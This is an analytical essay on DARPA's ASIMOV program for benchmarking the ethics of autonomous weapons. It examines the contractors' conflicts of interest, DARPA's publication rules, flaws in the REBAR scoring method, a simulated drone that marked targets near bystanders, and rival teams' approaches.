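It is unclear whether DARPA exercised the Phase II option or, if it did, which performers it kept. On the original schedule, a contract that began in October 2024 would have finished Phase I in October 2025 and Phase II in October 2026. A contract signed in mid-December 2024 would finish each phase about two months later. As of early December 2026, the planned 24 months are therefore over or nearly over, and much work would remain only if DARPA had started late, paused or extended the program.

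The fiscal 2026 budget request suggests that DARPA meant to continue ASIMOV. But DARPA published the request in June 2025, several months before the Phase I results were due, so it cannot reflect a decision based on those results. Some of the money may also have been for finishing Phase I, since fiscal 2026 began in October 2025. The fiscal 2027 budget would be a better guide, because DARPA had to prepare it around the time of the decision or later.

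Other signs are weaker still. DARPA describes ASIMOV in the present tense on its program page, but the page is undated. The paper on the REBAR drone benchmark came out in 2026, but it could report on Phase I alone, since researchers often publish months after finishing the work.

### Arms makers and the ethics of arms

Three of the seven performers belong to companies that make weapons. A philosopher from one of the rejected teams told The New Republic that it was "kind of an Onion headline" (after the satirical newspaper) for DARPA to pay Raytheon to work out the ethics of weapons that Raytheon was going to make. The reporter also asked Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control who had not applied, whether he worried that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons. He replied, "I mean, they do anyway."

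The first philosopher had lost the competition, but that doesn't refute the objection. A company could gain from its position without cheating. Each performer proposes what to measure, defines the readiness levels and writes the scoring method. A missile maker could sincerely choose measurements that its own software already records, and its products would then have an advantage if the military adopted the benchmark.

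Phase I requires open-source or other white-box algorithms, which limits this risk. In Phase II, however, DARPA lets the performers supply the algorithms, so a company could test its own software on its own benchmark.

The verification team is the main safeguard, since it can bring scenarios and government-owned algorithms that the company has not chosen. This should expose a benchmark that favors one company's software, but is less likely to expose one that is too lenient on everyone, because all the algorithms would do well. Leniency depends mainly on the threshold for each level, and DARPA does not say in the solicitation who sets it.

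The ethics advisers could object to a lenient threshold, but DARPA could overrule them. UNSW is a useful comparison because it doesn't sell missiles, though it is not a complete outsider. UNSW Canberra educates officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, and the partnership that supports the project exists partly to advance the shared security priorities of Australia, Britain and the United States. Competition between performers may be a stronger check than any one university. If six benchmarks give a low score to a drone operating in a crowded marketplace and the seventh gives it a high one, testers will know to examine the seventh.

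There is also a practical reason to include the arms makers. The benchmark needs information from inside a weapon's software, and the companies that write the software know what information it can provide. If they find the benchmark unusable, it may never be used outside the laboratory. DARPA could have got much of this advice without paying the companies to design benchmarks, for example through the technical panel, but it would have learned less about whether the companies' ideas worked.

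The conflict has limited consequences for now because ASIMOV does not approve weapons or issue a standard. It would become serious if a later program required companies to meet a rival's benchmark. Ownership of the technology would also matter then. When DARPA judged the bids, it considered whether each bidder's intellectual property terms would make it harder for the government to pass the technology on.

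### Public work that needs permission

When it announced the awards, DARPA said that the work "will be public" and that it intended the eventual tools to be open to the world for testing and use. In the solicitation, however, DARPA said it expected to require performers to get its permission before publishing any information or results from the program.

The restriction comes from US research policy, which normally lets universities and companies publish "fundamental" research freely. DARPA expected ASIMOV to fall outside that category, either because fundamental research could not meet the program's goals or because the results might reveal how military systems perform. A bidder could argue that its work was fundamental, but the government had sole discretion. It could also treat a subcontractor differently from the company that hired it, so a university on an industrial team might be free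 to publish when the team's leader was not.

The promise and the rule are compatible because DARPA can approve releases. It also expected all the proposals to be unclassified, and the technical panel needs DARPA to release material it can examine. But requiring permission lets the agency control what is published and when. A performer whose benchmark failed might not want to publish the failure, and DARPA could refuse permission if it did.

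The verification team's scores would be the most useful results for outsiders, because they would show how each benchmark performed on scenarios its designers had not picked. DARPA did not commit in the solicitation to publishing the scores. Without them, outsiders have to rely largely on what the performers write about their own benchmarks.

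## Contractors' benchmarks and the dispute over scoring ethics

The most detailed public account of a benchmark like those DARPA ordered is REBAR, short for Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness. Diller and colleagues, who work at Kitware, the University of Pennsylvania and several other organizations, credit DARPA with funding it but do not name ASIMOV. The connection is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, because they use the solicitation's terms, including Autonomy Readiness Levels, Instances and test ports. One of them, Arslan Basharat, is also the principal investigator Kitware named for its ASIMOV contract, and four of the six partners Kitware announced have co-authors on the paper.

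### From principles to a simulated flight

REBAR divides the five AI ethics principles into 43 key attributes, 121 behaviors and 135 observables. In one example, the attribute is object detection, the behavior is detecting objects relevant to the task, and the observable is detecting a specific vehicle. An attribute can count toward several principles. This avoids having to decide whether an off switch belongs under "reliable" or "governable", but one failure can then affect several principles.

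To create a test, a user describes a mission and a scene in ordinary English. A language model converts the description, which can include ranges such as "[1,2] vehicles [20-40] meters away", into settings for Falcon, a simulator made by Duality AI. Another program varies the settings to produce up to tens of thousands of versions. The drone's software flies the mission in each one, while the system logs its position, detections and decisions. REBAR then checks the logs to see which observables the drone achieved.

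Each observable has a table that rates, from 0 to 100, how difficult the scene makes it. The published sample, for detecting vehicles, has four factors: rain, fog, the drone's altitude and hours until solar noon. Suppose the rain is at level 1, the fog is at level 2, the drone is at 3,000 meters and solar noon is five hours away. The rain would rate 20, the fog 30, and the altitude and time at least 50 each. REBAR gives the scene the lowest of the four ratings, 20.

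This rule is cautious about successes, because a drone never gets credit for more than the easiest condition it faced, but it makes failures harder to interpret. By the same table, a flight at 6,000 meters through the thickest fog would rate only 10 if there was no rain, so a drone that missed a vehicle there would seem to have failed an easy test.

### Why a failure can raise the score

The drone either passes or fails each observable. In the vehicle example, it passes if it detects the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it. A pass earns the scene's difficulty rating, adjusted by at most a few points for how far the drone was from the threshold. A failure is left unscored rather than given a zero. The score at each higher level is the lowest among the scored items below it, and a separate confidence figure gives the share of items passed.

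Diller and colleagues illustrate this with an attribute that has two behaviors. One depends on observables rated 30 and 80, and the other on a single observable rated 50. The first two rows below are cases they work through, and the last two apply the same rules to other failures.

| What the drone fails | First behavior | Second behavior | Attribute score | Observables passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
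| Nothing (run 1) | 30 | 50 | 30 | 3 of 3 |
| The observable rated 30 (run 2) | 80 | 50 | 50 | 2 of 3 |
| The observable rated 80 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 2 of 3 |
| The observables rated 30 and 50 | 80 | No score | 80 | 1 of 3 |

The drone does worse in run 2 than in run 1, but its score rises from 30 to 50. The score is the lowest value among the items the drone passes, so failing the lowest-valued item removes it from the calculation and raises the score. The drone averages 40 over the two runs, with a confidence of 83%.

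The confidence figure is meant to deal with this problem. It falls to 66% in run 2, and over many runs it becomes a reliable estimate of how often the drone succeeds. Readers who see both numbers can tell that the drone failed something, but the score alone would be misleading, because a drone that passed everything in both runs would finish with 30, ten points less than one that did not. Testers could require a minimum confidence before a score counts, but Diller and colleagues do not set one. DARPA's sample label, "Responsible ARL5", has room for only one number.

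The formula for confidence also doesn't match the example. The formula defines an attribute's confidence as the share of the items directly below it that have a score. In run 2 both behaviors still have scores, so the attribute's confidence would be 100% and would not reflect the failure. The example gets 66% by counting the three observables instead, which is the more sensible method and presumably the intended one.

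Since a pass mostly returns the scene's rating, the score reflects how hard the testers made the scene more than how well the drone did. The confidence figure provides most of the information about the drone. It also gives every observable the same weight, so overlooking a parked truck could count against a drone as much as marking a target next to a family.

### The drone that ignored bystanders

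Diller and colleagues tried REBAR on a simulated four-rotor drone that looks for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reports what it finds. The drone flies to the area where intelligence places the target and sweeps it in parallel lines. It identifies or engages the target once it has met conditions that include a sufficiently confident detection, views from several angles and the same label in consecutive frames.

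The researchers generated 215 set-ups by varying the drone's direction of approach, the concealment, and the density and proximity of civilians. They describe the combinations as unique, but the values they list allow only 72, so there must have been repeats or changes in some other setting. (Three runs of each combination would make 216.)

Diller and colleagues report results for five of the 43 attributes. The drone did well at classifying civilians, classifying enemy forces and detecting objects in general, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders, even in scenes rated low in difficulty. They conclude that the drone should not go where civilians are likely to be.

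This is the best evidence so far that such a benchmark can be useful. The drone could identify bystanders and still marked targets beside them, so a test of recognition alone would have missed the problem. However, the problem may have been easy to find, because none of the researchers' listed conditions for engagement mentions bystanders. If the list is complete, the drone had no instruction to hold back, and anyone who read its rules could have predicted the result. Catching an obvious fault is a reasonable first check on a new benchmark, but it would be harder to catch a drone that took bystanders into account and gave them too little weight.

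The result also raises the question of how the attributes should interact. A drone that held back near civilians would sometimes leave its target unmarked, which might lower its result for mission accomplishment. REBAR's ethical assessment includes both restraint near civilians and mission accomplishment.

The experiments leave much of the benchmark untested. They involve one drone, and none of the five attributes concerns whether the expected harm to civilians would be proportionate. Diller and colleagues do not report a score for any whole principle, a comparison with human judgments, or results on DARPA's three metrics. They acknowledge that building the chain of attributes takes a lot of expert labor. They also acknowledge that a simulation cannot show whether a physical kill switch works, which leaves a serious gap in testing the "governable" principle.

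### Ethics or eyesight

DARPA wanted to score a weapon's ethical performance separately from its technical performance, but REBAR's sample table combines the two. It includes rain, fog, altitude and time of day, which make a vehicle harder to see but don't change what the drone ought to do about it. REBAR's broader five-step scale of "ethical tension" has the same problem. Its examples include finding an object in an open field on a clear day (level 1) and finding it among clutter in the rain (level 5), neither of which involves a moral choice.

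"Ethical difficulty" is a misleading name for what the sample table measures. The table would give a missile launcher beside a hospital the same rating as one in an empty field, as long as the weather, the time of day and the drone's altitude were the same. There is still a case for including the weather, because a soldier who fires into thick fog takes the moral risk of not knowing whom he is shooting at. DARPA also listed weather and object detection as possible observables, so Kitware's team was following the agency's suggestions. The sample table covers just one observable, and the experiments did vary the number and position of civilians.

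REBAR lets testers replace the drone's camera-based recognition with correct identifications supplied by the simulator. If the drone still marks targets near bystanders, recognition errors are not the cause. Diller and colleagues describe this option but do not report a comparison of results with and without it.

Another approach is to score the choice of target directly. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study from outside the program, does this for language models in simulated conflicts. It treats attacks on civilian targets as crossing a red line, and attacks on sites with both civilian and military uses as falling in a gray zone. These measures are crude, but it is clear why they count as ethical measures.

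### What the other teams have published

CoVar's benchmark is called GEARS (Gauging Ethical Autonomous Reliable Systems). CoVar (2024) says that it will define "a new mathematics of ethics" by representing scenarios and the commander's intent as knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a network of things and the relations between them. One might record that a launcher is 80 meters from a house, that two people live in the house, and that the commander wants the launcher destroyed before dark. CoVar plans to calculate an "ethical challenge rating" from the graph. This could capture ethics better than a table of weather conditions, since the graph includes what the commander wants and who might get hurt. But CoVar does not explain the difficult part, which is how to calculate the rating from the graph.

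Duality AI (2025) announced that its Falcon simulator would turn CoVar's graphs into scenes. Kitware's team also uses Falcon, so two of the seven competing benchmarks depend on the same software. If both benchmarks give similar results for a drone, that is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because an error in how Falcon simulates people or sensors could affect both.

Lockheed Martin's approach seems to be the one in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a workshop paper that two Lockheed employees wrote with Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech and Alan Wagner of Penn State. Arkin, a roboticist, published a book on governing lethal robots in 2009. The paper cites the solicitation and a DARPA contract. It starts with the claim that a weapon acts ethically and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

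Their readiness level has two parts. A number represents compliance with the law of war. 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. Optional letters show ethical abilities beyond the law. An "A", for example, stands for "double intention", the principle that an attacker must actively try to reduce civilian deaths, and make sacrifices to do so, rather than merely not intend them.

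Arkin and colleagues' scale handles the worst failures better than REBAR's. An illegal use scores zero, whereas in REBAR a failed item drops out of the score. Arkin and colleagues also assess a weapon's design and testing records as well as its behavior in simulation, which suits principles such as "traceable" that apply mainly to developers. The higher scores are harder to understand, because it isn't obvious what it would mean for a strike to be 20% better than lawful. The paper describes a test case, in which a drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi, but reports no results.

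UNSW and Arizona State University have said little about how their benchmark works. Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the project, said that earlier international discussion had stayed at "a level of generality" and that the team wants to evaluate particular systems. The closest published work is the UNSW study of weights, in which changing the formula reversed the ranking of two scenarios. Akay and colleagues acknowledge Defense Department funding through UNSW but do not name ASIMOV.

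They assume that someone has already found acceptable ways to measure each ethical attribute, which is what DARPA is paying the performers to do. They argue that an attribute deserves more weight if it helps to tell situations apart, and they accept that casualties should therefore count for less if they are high in every scenario. This makes sense for choosing between equally deadly options, but a commander might also want to know that all of them are terrible.

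Saab says it is developing a framework called RESPECT with MIT. SEED-SET, the DARPA-funded method that learns an evaluator's preferences by comparing pairs of outcomes, probably comes from the same project, because two people Saab names, Devesh Upadhyay and Chuchu Fan, also co-wrote the SEED-SET paper. Parashar and colleagues tested SEED-SET on power grids, a firefighting drone and traffic routes rather than on weapons.

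SEED-SET separates facts from values more clearly than REBAR does. One model predicts measurable results, such as the cost of a power network and how well it serves neglected areas. Another learns how much a particular group cares about each result. When the researchers switched from a group that cared about neglected areas to one that cared about cost, the method selected a cheap network that served those areas poorly. SEED-SET also treats the system under test as a black box, so it could work on weapons whose makers won't reveal their software, though its results would not show whether good behavior came from good reasoning or luck. MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* reports that the researchers still need a user study to find out whether the scenarios help people make decisions.

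The remaining performers, RTX and Systems & Technology Research, do not seem to have published technical work from the program.

### Whether ethics can be scored

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for robot arms control, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative". He argued that a computer can practice chess billions of times, but that people develop moral character over a lifetime, partly by learning from their poor decisions.

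REBAR's main finding partly answers Asaro's objection. The researchers counted how often a drone marked targets near civilians, which is useful for a commander to know and does not require the drone to have a moral character. The objection is stronger against the scale from 0 to 100. REBAR averages its scores, which raises the same problem as averaging readiness levels, and nobody has shown that 40 points earned in fog are equivalent to 40 earned near a school. It also lets users change the difficulty tables, so two military units could give the same flight different scores. DARPA wanted numbers that outsiders could verify, but outsiders could do so only if they knew and accepted the tables the testers had used.

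Peggy Wu, a research scientist at RTX, told the magazine that a machine might have something like doubt if it could recognize that it could have acted differently and then assess whether it should have. "The idea of doubt for us is really more like probability," she said, adding that the calculations quickly become enormous. A drone's software could calculate a 99% probability that an object is a radar and still have no estimate of whether destroying it is worth the lives of the people next to it.

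Jeremy Davis, the University of Georgia philosopher who applied for a contract, is more worried about the people using the machine. He fears that soldiers will say, "I killed this guy because the computer told me to." REBAR's test drone is the sort of system he means, because it marks targets that someone else may act on. But the benchmark scores only the drone, and the published tests do not include a soldier deciding whether to trust it. A good score could make the problem worse by giving the soldier another reason not to check. Diller and colleagues' warning about civilian areas shows how a bad score could help, if it reaches the person who decides where to send the drone.

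Akay and colleagues would have a human commander approve the measures and later choose among a few options that the simulation has selected. They also suggest that an autonomous weapon could use their method to derive the weights itself and then decide whether to fire. That would make a tool for testing weapons part of a weapon's own decision-making, as Davis fears, but with even less human involvement.

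Another applicant told the magazine that in theory a machine could follow the law of armed conflict far more strictly than people do. This is plausible for rules that software can check, such as staying out of a prohibited zone, but less so for proportionality, which legally requires a judgment. REBAR's published results do not cover proportionality.

Rebecca Crootof defends the program on the grounds that it would be useful to find out whether a computer can capture ethics. That defense holds even if the program fails, provided someone says beforehand what failure would look like. For example, experienced officers might consistently disagree with a benchmark's difficulty ratings, or two benchmarks might rank the same drones in opposite orders. The contractors have not published either comparison. REBAR shows that engineers can build every step from principle to score, which was not certain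 in 2024, but no one has yet tested it in a way that could show the score to be wrong.

T. J. Klausutis, the program manager, concedes most of the critics' point. "Ethics are hard. Quantifying ethics is even harder," he said in DARPA's announcement of the contracts, and he described the problem as having "an infinite set of variables". He expected the program to at least help the field reach consensus, but the published designs do not yet reflect one. REBAR gives a score out of 100 and a confidence figure, Arkin and colleagues give a number with letters attached, and SEED-SET learns a separate scale for each group of evaluators. A military tester who received all three results for the same drone could not convert one into another.
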